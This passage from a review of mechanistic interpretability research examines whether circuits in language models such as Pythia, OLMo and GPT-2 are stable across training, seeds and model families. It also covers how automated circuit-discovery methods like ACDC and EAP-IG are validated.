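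Adding different kinds of head together can also hide a change of method. In an invented example, name movers account for 60 per cent of the effect at the first step and copy suppression heads for 15 per cent. If those figures later swap, the score is still 75 per cent, although the model has gone from mostly copying "Mary" to mostly suppressing "John". The second score has a similar problem. The researchers checked that the S-inhibition heads carry information about position, but the score would not show a change in the balance between position information and name information.

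A score of 50 per cent also means that heads of other kinds produce half the effect at that step. If those other heads had taken over, the scores would have fallen, and they didn't. The same kinds of head therefore continue to produce much of the effect at each step. Steady performance alone wouldn't show this, but the scores don't establish that the model combines the heads' outputs in the same way. The Clock and Pizza algorithms, for example, both arrange numbers in circles but calculate sums differently.

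In Pythia-1B, the main head for subject-verb agreement shifts during training from the last layer to an earlier one, where later neurons can use its output. A score that measured only whether some head carried the subject's grammatical number would have stayed high during that change.

### Circuits in larger models

Larger Pythia models tend to have larger circuits. Tigges and colleagues averaged the number of parts in each circuit over all checkpoints and found that the average correlated with model size at 0.9 for the later-years task, 0.72 for both IOI and agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. They suggest that larger models spread each role over more heads rather than giving every head a narrower job.

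These correlations rest on only six models, the Pythia sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so only the result for later years would be significant. The number of weights is also a poor guide to how many heads a circuit can use, since Pythia-1B has fewer heads than Pythia-410M.

### Five ways for circuits to correspond

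Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that researchers need to state what they expect to carry over from one model to another. He distinguishes five kinds of correspondence:

- **Functional:** parts in both models do the same job.
- **Positional:** they are in the same layer, or equally deep relative to the size of the model.
- **Developmental:** they form at similar points in training.
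- **Relational:** they interact with other parts in similar ways, as when an induction head depends on a previous token head.
- **Configurational:** they occupy corresponding regions or shapes in the space of weights or activations.

A head's number within its layer isn't on the list because it is arbitrary. A transformer's design makes head 3 of a layer no more likely than head 5 to copy names. Trott considers functional correspondence the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and treats the other kinds of correspondence as additional information. In Trott's terms, the three scores for IOI measure a mixture of functional and relational correspondence.

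Trott tested two of the five, timing and position, on heads that attend to the previous token. He used nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, and gave the models sentences from ten English stories. If A(i, i−1) is a head's attention from token i to the token before it, its score on a sentence of n tokens is

R = [sum of A(i, i−1) for i = 2 to n] / (n − 1)

A score of 1 would mean that the head always attends entirely to the previous token.

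In all four model sizes, strong attention to the previous token emerged around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. One curve fitted to all the models explained 95 per cent of the variation in the score of each model's highest-scoring head over training. In larger models, this score began rising slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher level.

The heads' positions were less regular. In the smallest model, the highest-scoring head was in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Trott found some sign of a peak in the middle layers across model sizes, but little consistency overall. When a previous token head develops in one seed can therefore be used to predict fairly well when one will develop in another, but not exactly where.

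The curves for two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, and the curves for two different sizes had an average of 0.95. High correlations are easy to get here because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will look alike. Twelve of the 16 checkpoints come from step 1,000 or earlier, so the study provides little evidence about later changes. Because each curve follows whichever head scores highest at that checkpoint, one head could replace another without changing the curve. Trott measured only attention and did not test whether the models use these heads in their predictions.

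### Induction heads in three models

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compares Pythia-1B with two models from another family, testing up to ten checkpoints of each. OLMo 1B has a conventional design like Pythia's. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion weights for each token.

The test used 2,000 strings of random tokens in which a pair such as "A B" appeared once and "A" appeared again at the end. Xu counted a head as an induction head if its attention from the second "A" to "B" was at least 50 times its average attention to other positions.

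Induction heads appeared by about 6 billion tokens in Pythia-1B and 10 billion in OLMo 1B. OLMoE already had them at its first public checkpoint, after 20 billion tokens. OLMo 1B trained on about ten times as much text as Pythia-1B, so the number of tokens seems a better guide to when these heads form than the fraction of training completed. The checkpoints are too far apart to compare the timing more precisely.

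In Pythia-1B, a head's output began to change before the head met the test. Xu measured how many directions the output used across the 2,000 strings. If σᵢ is the strength of the output along direction i,

pᵢ = σᵢ² / (sum of all σ²)

participation ratio = exp(−sum of pᵢ log pᵢ)

A head that always wrote along one direction would have a ratio of 1, and one that wrote equally along ten would have a ratio of 10. For head 4.4, the ratio rose from 2.6 to 27.4 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion training tokens, but the head didn't pass the induction test until 6.3 billion. A high ratio suggests that a head has specialised, but we can't tell from it what the head does, because heads with quite different roles also have high ratios.

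The heads changed considerably with further training. In Pythia-1B, five heads passed the test at 6 billion tokens and three passed at the end of training, with two in common. That gives a Jaccard similarity of 2/6, or 0.33. OLMo 1B also scored 0.33, and OLMoE scored 0.29. In OLMo 1B, the circuit changed only because heads joined it.

Xu ablated the heads that had stopped passing the test, to find out whether they still mattered. In Pythia-1B, ablating the three such heads lowered accuracy on the random strings by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit first formed, but made no meaningful difference at the end of training. By then, all three had become attention sinks, which give most of their attention to the first token, whatever it is.

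In OLMoE, by contrast, head 6.1 at first gave "B" 156 times the average attention and ended at the average, yet removing it at the end of training still caused a 3.1-point drop. It had become a duplicate token head, attending to the first "A" instead of to "B". Induction requires finding that earlier occurrence, so the head was now doing a different step of the same process. Another OLMoE head that dropped out, 10.2, became an attention sink, and removing it had almost no effect.

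The points lost at the end of training need careful reading because the models by then got only about 4 to 5 per cent of the random strings right. Small absolute changes are therefore large relative ones, and removing random heads could sometimes shift accuracy by several points. Xu compared each result with 4 to 8 random removals from the same layers, and the result for head 6.1 clearly stood out from these. It shows that a head can appear lost in a test based on attention patterns when it has only changed its role within the circuit. The tests that Tigges and colleagues used to classify induction heads have the same weakness.

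Once a head became an attention sink, it stayed one. In OLMo 1B, the share of heads that were sinks rose from 7 to 70 per cent between 117 and 264 billion training tokens, long after induction heads had formed. In Pythia-1B and OLMoE, the share rose more gradually.

### Directions shared by separate models

Comparing heads may be the wrong way to look for what models have in common. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looks instead for a small group of directions in the activations that a task depends on, which he calls an algorithmic core. The search begins with two matrices. H contains a layer's activations on many prompts, with the average subtracted, and J contains the gradients, which show how strongly the answer would respond to a small change in each activation. A technique called singular value decomposition splits their product into ranked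 pieces:

H Jᵀ = U Σ Vᵀ

The highest-ranked pieces identify directions along which the activations vary a lot and to which the answer is sensitive. If P projects an activation vector h onto those directions, then Ph keeps only the core and h − Ph removes it. A core is sufficient if the model can still do the task when we replace h with Ph, and necessary if performance falls close to chance when we replace h with h − Ph.

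A toy example shows why this might help. Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers with different seeds to predict a sequence of four symbols in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Each network had a 64-dimensional hidden state but needed only three of those dimensions, its core. The three cores pointed in almost perpendicular directions, so comparing them directly would have shown little in common. After the best linear alignment, their contents had a correlation of about 0.99. In Trott's terms, the cores correspond in configuration only after rotation and rescaling.

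Schiffman then studied six pretrained models: the three smaller sizes of GPT-2, Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. In each, subject-verb agreement depended on a single direction in a late layer. His score is the probability that a plural subject produces a stronger preference for plural verbs than a singular subject does, so 0.5 is chance level and 0 is complete reversal. In every model, the score was at least 0.91 when he kept only that direction, at most 0.25 when he removed it, and at most 0.10 when he reversed it. For example, after "The key next to the cabinets", reversing the direction cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

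The models' positions along this direction were also correlated across prompts, at 0.92 to 0.97 among the GPT-2 models and 0.62 to 0.94 between families. Some correlation is expected, because any two models that choose verbs correctly must separate singular subjects from plural ones by the time they produce an answer. But the correlations stayed positive after Schiffman removed the effects of the subject's number and the distracting noun's number, which suggests that the models also share some finer distinctions. A shared direction near the output does not show how each model identifies the subject.

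IOI is a harder test because it takes several steps. One core at the final word could reverse the answer, but removing it left most of the behaviour intact. Schiffman therefore extracted a second core at the repeated name. Together the cores had 16 to 143 dimensions, depending on the model. Keeping only these two gave scores above 0.99 on new sentences, and removing both lowered the score to 0.53 to 0.69.

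He then fitted a matrix A to predict the core at the final word from the core at the repeated name:

change at the final word ≈ A · (change at the repeated name)

Swapping the core at the repeated name caused a change at the final word, and a model's own matrix predicted 77 per cent of that change on average. A matrix taken from another model predicted 60 per cent after the two models' activations were aligned, and none when the alignment was deliberately scrambled. This is better evidence of a shared method than the agreement result, because it concerns how one stage affects the next. But the matrix summarises everything that happens between the two words, and different arrangements of heads could produce the same matrix.

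### Features that persist

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, asked whether individual features last through training. They trained separate sparse autoencoders on four layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, at seven checkpoints. They matched features from one checkpoint to the next by correlating their activity on 20,000 tokens, and accepted matches with a correlation of at least 0.5.

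Only 51 features in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M were stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after the start of training, although the finished models had 2,408 and 4,114 active features. Most of the stable features, 37 and 29 respectively, were already present at step 1,000. Failing to match a feature between checkpoints doesn't always mean that the model changed, because two autoencoders can split the same activations into different features.

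Persistent features settled early on what they responded to, but their directions in the residual stream kept changing. When the researchers replaced these features' directions in the finished Pythia-160M with those from step 1,000, the model's prediction error rose by 0.96 nats (the unit of the training loss), about as much as when they removed the features. A feature can therefore keep its function even though a researcher looking for its old direction would miss it.

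Removing all 51 persistent features from Pythia-160M raised the error by 0.90 nats, compared with 0.57 nats for removing 49 other features that were about as general but less persistent. The uncertainty ranges for these two figures overlap. The gap was clearer in Pythia-410M, where the increases were 0.52 and 0.14 nats.

These features may not be part of language circuits. In Pythia-160M, 19 of the 51 were hard to interpret, and many of those responded to broken characters and fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text. Removing those 19 caused nearly all the damage. The other 32 were easier to interpret and responded to features of text such as word endings and connectives, but removing them had almost no measurable effect. Stecher and colleagues did not test whether known circuits, such as those for names or verbs, depend on persistent features.

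### Which findings rest on Pythia alone?

| Finding | Model families | Several seeds of each pretrained model? |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers form between 2 and 8 billion tokens | Pythia | No |
| The same kinds of head do much of the work on IOI throughout training | Pythia | No |
| Larger models have larger circuits | Pythia | No |
| Previous token heads form near step 1,000 | Pythia | Yes, nine at each size |
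| About 50 features persist through training | Pythia | No |
| Induction heads form early and partly change later | Pythia and OLMo | No |
| Agreement depends on one late direction | GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen | No |

Relying on one model family matters most for the results on timing. The standard Pythia models all read the same text in the same order, so their heads might form at the same time because of something in that text. The runs Trott used are a partial check. The extra seeds also changed the order of the text, and previous token heads still formed at about the expected point in training, but the text itself and the training settings were the same.

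Induction heads have also been studied outside Pythia. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a 2022 study of 34 transformers in which every model with more than one layer changed abruptly at about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, as induction heads formed. Name movers are more specialised, and their 2-to-8-billion-token range comes only from Pythia. Schiffman's comparison covers more model families but only finished models, so it can't show when their shared directions formed or whether they stayed the same during training.

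## How is a circuit checked when nobody knows the right answer?

Nobody knows the true circuit in GPT-2, so researchers have to check a proposed circuit indirectly. They can see whether an automatic search finds the parts that people found by hand, test the search on models they built to contain a known circuit, or measure how well the model performs when they corrupt everything outside the circuit. Recent work on Pythia raises a harder problem, because it suggests that one task can have many circuits that pass these checks equally well.

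### Removing connections one by one

Finding a circuit by hand takes a long series of patching experiments to decide which connections matter. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this step with an algorithm called ACDC. It needs a set of prompts, a set of corrupted prompts and a threshold, τ. ACDC starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output. At each part, it goes through the incoming connections, gives one of them its value from the corrupted prompt, and removes that connection permanently if

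D(model ‖ circuit without the connection) − D(model ‖ circuit) < τ

ACDC uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, to measure how much losing a connection changes the predictions, and removes the connection if they hardly change. Each removal affects later tests, so the order of testing can matter, as Conmy and colleagues found in one case.

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. In a run on indirect object identification (IOI), every head it kept belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues described. But the results depended heavily on the choice of corrupted prompts and performance measure. On IOI, for example, ACDC did worse with the logit difference than with the divergence.

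ACDC is also slow because it runs the model separately for each connection. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that extracting 75 circuits from Pythia models with at most 1.4 billion weights took about 736 GPU hours.

### Estimating every connection at once

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the separate runs with an estimate. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores each connection as

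estimated change in loss = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient of the loss

The loss can be the logit difference with its sign reversed. Scoring every connection in the model takes one run on the clean prompt, one on the corrupted prompt, and one backward pass to compute the gradients. The researchers then keep the connections with the largest scores in absolute value.

Syed and colleagues compared EAP and ACDC with circuits that people had found for three tasks. EAP matched those circuits best on two of the tasks. This is surprising because EAP only approximates the patching effects that ACDC measures, and the approximation was poor where the researchers checked it. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the R² between EAP's estimates and the measured effects was only 0.27, and the estimates tended to be about twice as large.

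One possible reason is that the answer key, the circuit people found, is imperfect. If they missed a connection that the model really uses, the test penalizes a search for finding it. Syed and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the test only works on tasks that people have already worked out. They suggest running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining connections, which did better than EAP alone on the Python task.

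Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, tried to fix a different weakness, which is that EAP misses a connection if the gradient is zero at the clean prompt. Like Marks and colleagues, they used integrated gradients. Their version, EAP-IG, mixes the token vectors of the two prompts in m steps, from mostly corrupted to fully clean, and averages the gradient over those steps:

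score = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · (1/m) · sum of the gradients at the m steps

In an invented example, a connection carries 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the gradients at five steps are −1.5, −1.5, 0, 0 and 0. EAP uses only the last gradient, so its score is zero. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient, −0.6, by the change of −2 and estimates that corrupting the connection would raise the loss by 1.2.

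Five steps were enough in practice, so EAP-IG needs about five times as much computation as EAP, which is still far less than testing each connection separately. Unlike EAP, it can also use the Kullback–Leibler divergence as its loss. EAP takes the gradient at the unaltered model, where the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is zero too.

Hanna and colleagues measured faithfulness on six tasks in GPT-2 small instead of counting matches with known circuits. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 connections. EAP had chosen many heads but no connections into them, and had missed the connection from the token vectors to the first MLP, which the circuit needs. With the same measure of performance, EAP-IG equalled or beat EAP on every task. But on IOI, both levelled off at about 60 per cent of the model's performance, while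 circuits based on real patching effects quickly passed 80 per cent.

The study also shows why overlap can't replace a test of performance. The circuit for completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems" had a node overlap of 0.58 with the circuit for naming a capital's country. The "gems" circuit, which is much larger, had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the "gems" task.

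### Models with a known circuit

Researchers can build a known circuit into a model, for example by using a tool called Tracr to compile a program into its weights, so that they don't have to rely on circuits found by people. Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on two compiled models, one that reverses a list and one that reports, at each position, the share of items so far that are the letter "x".

ACDC did poorly on both when it replaced activations with their values on corrupted inputs. When it used zeros instead, it recovered the circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero. This may be because some connections carry the same value on the original and corrupted inputs, so swapping one for the other has no effect and the connection appears useless. Because the correct circuits were known, researchers could tell that the choice of replacement was at fault rather than the search itself. But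 zeros may not suit GPT-2, because they can damage the model in ways unrelated to the task.

The models in the InterpBench collection are trained to contain a given circuit. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, used a similar approach to check a test of whether two models solve a task the same way. They hand-coded six transformers that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count the numbers. For each of the six, they generated 100 variants with different designs and weights but the same method.

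One test of whether models A and B use the same method changes parts of A outside its circuit, then checks whether A's internal representations are closer to those of the altered copy or those of B. If the methods match, neither the copy nor B should be consistently closer, which gives a score of 1. The score is 0 if each model is always closer to its own altered copy. Variants of the same method scored higher than different methods did. The four sorting methods averaged 0.43 among themselves and 0.01 against the counting methods.

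Sun and Toneva then applied the test to IOI. GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.13 against each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This fits earlier evidence that the two families use somewhat different circuits. But the models in each family also share a design and training text, which could make their representations alike even if their methods differed. The test also requires knowing which parts are outside the circuit, so its results on GPT-2 and Pythia depend on the published circuits being right.

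A benchmark called MIB (2025) instead compares search methods on a shared set of tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that a version of EAP-IG had the best average result on MIB, and that other gradient methods were competitive. But a good average on shared tasks doesn't guarantee a good circuit on a new one. The same paper found EAP-IG much weaker than ACDC on a copying task in Pythia. In models with at least 160 million weights, EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's circuits with the same number of connections recovered 79 to 99 per cent. Part of the gap may come from how the connections were chosen after EAP-IG scored them. The researchers kept the highest-scoring ones, which don't always join up into a working circuit. Hanna and colleagues used a greedy search to reduce this problem.

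### Testing transcoders on the greater-than circuit

Researchers can also test new methods on a known circuit in GPT-2. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used the greater-than circuit to test cross-layer transcoders. A cross-layer transcoder reads the input to each MLP and predicts the output of that MLP and all later ones, using a small number of active features. Researchers can then trace how these features affect one another and the model's answer. The greater-than task suits this test because MLPs perform most of the computation.

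Goodfire trained a transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small and traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Many of the important features raised the scores of larger numbers, as the MLPs in the known circuit do. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" is in layer 8. In ordinary text, it is most active just before later years. On the task, it favoured years above 12, and especially those above 60, almost regardless of the start year, whereas the neurons in the known circuit depend much more on the start year.

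Other features fitted less well. One was active only when the start year was 11 and raised the scores of years around 11, so it was more like an entry in a lookup table than a general comparison. Another raised the scores of small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. A third raised the scores of even years after odd start years. In ordinary text, this feature is active on words such as "and" in "pros and cons", and Goodfire suggests that it represents opposites in general.

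These mismatches don't prove that the transcoder is wrong. Goodfire chose the features using a single prompt, and features that matter only for 1711 might disappear from an average over many prompts. It also used a scoring method designed for neurons, which write to the residual stream once, whereas a transcoder feature writes to it in several layers. The known circuit is also incomplete, since its published description doesn't explain exactly how the MLPs compare numbers. Ablating the unexpected features would show whether GPT-2 small depends on what they represent.

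### Scores that change with the test

Faithfulness depends on what replaces the parts outside the circuit, as the 2024 rescoring of the IOI circuit showed. The effect was more extreme in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia. Its circuits kept an average of 89.5 to 93.8 per cent of the models' accuracy when values from corrupted prompts replaced everything else. When zeros were used instead, the circuits produced the right verb only 33 to 51 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

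The lower scores don't mean that the circuits are wrong, but a faithfulness score is incomplete without the type of ablation.

Other researchers have applied formal hypothesis tests to published circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites Shi and colleagues (2024) as evidence that many of these circuits don't pass strict tests of both sufficiency (the circuit can do the task without the rest of the model) and necessity (the model can't do the task without the circuit). The IOI circuit's failures on particular sentences, which an average score hides, are consistent with this.

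Researchers compare the effect of removing a circuit with that of removing random parts, to rule out the possibility that removing anything of the same size would do as much damage. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a small model on children's stories and had it recall a code word from earlier in the text. Removing four heads cut its accuracy from about 96 to 20 per cent, while removing four random heads from the same layer had no effect.

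Even with this control, where a circuit ends depends on the cutoff. In Pythia-1B, Xu's usual cutoff gives an induction circuit of three heads, and removing them produces 94 per cent of the full effect. A lower cutoff gives six heads, and removing them produces the full effect. Both lists are defensible, so a paper that reports only one makes the boundary look sharper than it is.

### Can one task have many circuits?

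All these checks are easier to interpret if each task has only one circuit. Méloux and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in networks trained on Boolean functions (rules that turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output) and small enough to examine exhaustively. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that a single network could have several circuits that made no errors, one circuit could have several valid interpretations, and several algorithms could fit the same network. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network. A poor search can't account for this number, because the researchers examined every candidate.

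*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* looks for the same problem in Pythia. Its main task is copying. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word and ten more random words, then repeats the first five, and the model has to predict the target. The rule doesn't depend on which words are used, so the researchers could vary how common the words were without changing the task. They sorted words into four bands, from rare to common, by their counts in the Pile, and matched word lengths across the bands. A fifth condition mixed words from all four.

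They ran ACDC on five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, and repeated every condition three times in each model with newly drawn words, which produced 75 circuits. The circuits did well on standard tests. In models with at least 160 million weights, each circuit recovered at least 80 per cent of the model's accuracy on its own kind of prompt. Every circuit outperformed 100 random sets of the same number of connections, and removing any one of the 75 reduced the model's accuracy to at most 0.44 per cent.

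Circuits for rare words were also larger than those for common words in all but the smallest model. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands got 92.1 per cent of the common-word prompts right, but circuits from the two more common bands got only 71.7 per cent of the rare-word prompts right. From these results alone, a researcher could conclude that Pythia copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

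To test that conclusion, the researchers started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions, which they call the universal core. They added the connections that were specific to one condition and measured how much accuracy rose on each kind of prompt:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the circuit's own condition

If the added connections were specialised, they would help mainly in their own condition, and the ratio of the gain in other conditions to the gain in their own would be far below 1. In Pythia-1.4B, they raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points in their own condition and by 73.3 points in the others, a ratio of 0.97. In the results below, overlap is the Jaccard similarity of the circuits' connections.

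| Model | Overlap within a condition | Overlap between conditions | Share of circuit accuracy from universal core | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% | 97% |

The universal core defines what the circuits share too strictly, especially in the largest model. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of circuit performance in every model with more than 70 million weights. Connections specific to one condition recovered none of it on their own, and only 1 to 2 per cent of them appeared in all three repetitions.

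Repeating the search within one condition also gave different circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27 per cent of connections appeared in all three repetitions. Yet across the five models, circuits performed almost exactly as well on another repetition's prompts as on their own. The paper calls the overall pattern phantom specialisation, meaning that different circuits apparently carry out the same computation.

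Activation patching supports this without relying on ACDC's circuits. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt with one kind of word into a prompt with another. In models with at least 160 million weights, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts had the same kind of word.

Word frequency does affect how late in the network the final prediction settles. When the researchers converted the residual stream into predictions after each layer, the prediction settled 78 to 90 per cent of the way through the layers for rare words and 61 to 72 per cent for common ones.

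### A small advantage that remains

The added connections helped slightly more in their own condition, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. The paper attributes this advantage to the use of corrupted-prompt values, because it disappeared when the researchers used zeros. That argument is weak for the larger models, whose accuracy then fell almost to zero, leaving little room for an advantage to appear. With average values, transfer efficiency in Pythia-1.4B was only 66 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant, but it doesn't support the idea that the advantage comes only from corrupted-prompt values.

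A second search method, EAP-IG, gives better support for the paper's main claim. It found quite different connections, and its circuits had no consistent advantage in their own condition. The largest advantage was 4.6 points, and in some settings the circuits did better in the other conditions.

### Keeping whole heads inflates the score

Differences between circuits are easy to miss if a test keeps all the outgoing connections of any head or MLP with at least one chosen connection, including those that the search removed. In Pythia-1.4B, the universal core had an accuracy of about 12 per cent when the researchers kept only its own connections. Keeping all the outgoing connections of those heads and MLPs raised accuracy by 85 percentage points. The smallest increase was 22 points, in Pythia-70M.

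Many well-known results come from the more lenient kind of test. For example, the IOI circuit's faithfulness of 87 per cent was measured with all the connections between its heads left in place. The score is good evidence that those heads matter, but it doesn't show much about which of the connections are necessary. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* therefore recommends testing exact connections and treating scores for whole parts as an upper limit.

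### The same test on verbs

The researchers repeated the main comparisons on subject-verb agreement. The model had to choose between "is" and "are" after a subject and a second noun of the opposite number. Both nouns came from the same frequency band. This produced another 75 circuits. Removing any of them from the model cut accuracy to below 1 per cent.

For the three bands with matched word lengths, transfer efficiency was 94 to 99 per cent. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered an average of 99.6 to 103.8 per cent of circuit accuracy, depending on the model. Only Pythia-410M's circuits had an advantage on their own band that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and that advantage was 1.9 points.

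Some of the copying results did not recur on verbs. Circuits for rare nouns were not consistently larger than circuits for common nouns, and in four of the five models they transferred less well to common nouns than common-noun circuits did to rare ones. This suggests that the lopsided transfer on the copying task came from the size of the circuits rather than from a general property of rare words. The researchers did not repeat the activation patching, the comparison with EAP-IG or the test of whole parts on verbs.

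### Could the tests detect a real difference?

A finding of no specialisation means little if the tests can't detect it, so the researchers built a case where it exists. They trained ten small four-layer transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a word from earlier in the prompt or ignore the prompt's other words and answer from a table memorised during training. Two prompts that differ only in the cue can therefore have different answers.

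Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of those, removing the attention heads in the last three layers impaired copying but not the memorised answers, and removing the MLPs in those layers had the opposite effect. So the researchers knew, before searching for any circuits, that these six used different parts for the two rules.

The same procedure then found the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789 and worked almost perfectly on one another's prompts. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other (their transfer efficiency was −5.6 per cent).

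This makes it unlikely that the procedure misses every real difference. But the control is an easy case because one rule relies on attention and the other on MLPs. If Pythia copied rare and common words through different features inside the same head, the tests could miss the difference. ACDC also keeps or removes each connection at all token positions, so it can't show whether two circuits use the same connection at different positions. The evidence comes from one family of models, two tasks and one kind of variation in the input.

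Other variations may reveal real differences, as the families of IOI circuits for different name orders suggest. But given the copying study, researchers need more evidence than differing connections to show that a difference is real.

### What a circuit claim can still assert

Faithfulness is evidence that a circuit's parts are enough for the task, on the tested inputs and with the stated ablation. If removing those parts destroys the behaviour, at least some of them are also necessary. Neither result rules out other ways the model could do the task.

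Claims about which kinds of components a circuit uses can be more secure than a list of its connections. In the copying circuits, induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token were concentrated in the universal core. In Pythia-1.4B, the core included all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head. The claim that Pythia copies sequences using these two kinds of heads therefore holds even though the exact connections vary.

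Repeating the search helps identify stable connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends running at least three searches with fresh prompts, or five for models with a billion weights or more, and keeping the connections that appear in most of the searches. Researchers who claim that two circuits work differently should also test each on the other's prompts. They should compare circuits within a single model, because pooling models of different sizes can create false patterns. Across the five pooled Pythia models, the share of a circuit's connections in the universal core had a correlation of 0.96 with the circuit's relative size, but the average correlation within individual models was 0.01.

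Hanna and colleagues suggest that there may be fewer valid circuits than faithfulness alone implies. Many circuits can reproduce a model's answers, but they argue that a circuit that is also complete should be relatively unique. If two connections can do the same job, ACDC may remove whichever it tests first, so different runs can produce different circuits. A complete circuit would contain both connections, just as the IOI circuit includes backup heads. The four standard scores in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* don't measure completeness, so some of its 75 circuits may be different incomplete pieces of one larger circuit. The paper leaves open whether Pythia has several independent routes for copying, and says that finding out would require ablating several of the circuits.

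## Do findings in toy models hold in pretrained ones?

Some findings do hold, such as induction heads, which researchers first explained in small attention-only networks and later found in GPT-2, Pythia and OLMo. Other findings carried over only in part. There is evidence that pretrained models represent numbers as points on circles, as the modular addition network does, but researchers disagree about how these models add. A tiny network trained only on the name task needs two heads, far fewer than GPT-2 small uses. Researchers have also built models that fall between toy and pretrained ones, training them on ordinary code or stories while forcing most of their weights to zero.

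### Induction heads

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, a previous token head in the first layer records at "B" that "A" came before it. At the second "A", an induction head in the second layer uses that record to find "B" and copy it into the prediction.

The search for the record depends on how the two heads' matrices combine. If x(i) is the token vector at position i and the first head attends only to the previous token, the induction head's attention score for position j is roughly

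score(i, j) ≈ x(i)ᵀ · W_QK · W_OV · x(j − 1)

Here W_QK belongs to the induction head and W_OV to the previous token head. The score is high when the current token matches the token before position j. A one-layer model can't make this match, because its key at "B" contains only "B" and its position. The two heads work even if "A B" never appeared in training, so they also work on random strings.

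*In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*, a 2022 paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, explored the hypothesis that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text to improve its later predictions. Its evidence was causal for small attention-only models but mostly correlational for larger models with MLPs.

Later ablations on random strings support the narrower claim that pretrained models such as Pythia-1B use induction heads to continue repeated patterns. But these heads also have uses not seen in the toy model, such as helping GPT-2 small locate a repeated name or the start year of a war. Pretrained models can also have many more of them. The two-step algorithm therefore carried over well, but the two-layer model was a poor guide to how many heads would run it or how later parts of the model would use its output.

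Continuing a repeated string is also much simpler than learning a new task from a few examples, so the ablations on random strings don't show whether induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning in general.

### Addition

The modular addition network places numbers on circles and adds their angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark argued in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B do something similar in ordinary addition of numbers below 100. In their account, each number lies on a helix, which combines several circles with a straight line. The line represents the number's size, which modular addition doesn't require because its answers wrap around.

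The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which suit decimal numbers. The circle with period 10 represents the last digit, so 2, 32 and 82 share a position on it. Nothing in the toy network's task favored such periods, since each number was a single token and the modulus was 113.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) gives a different account, based partly on the same models. According to the paper, the models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, each implemented by MLP neurons that respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. For 47 + 35, one group of neurons might make answers in the eighties more likely, and another might make answers ending in 2 more likely. Together the two groups single out 82, which neither could do alone.

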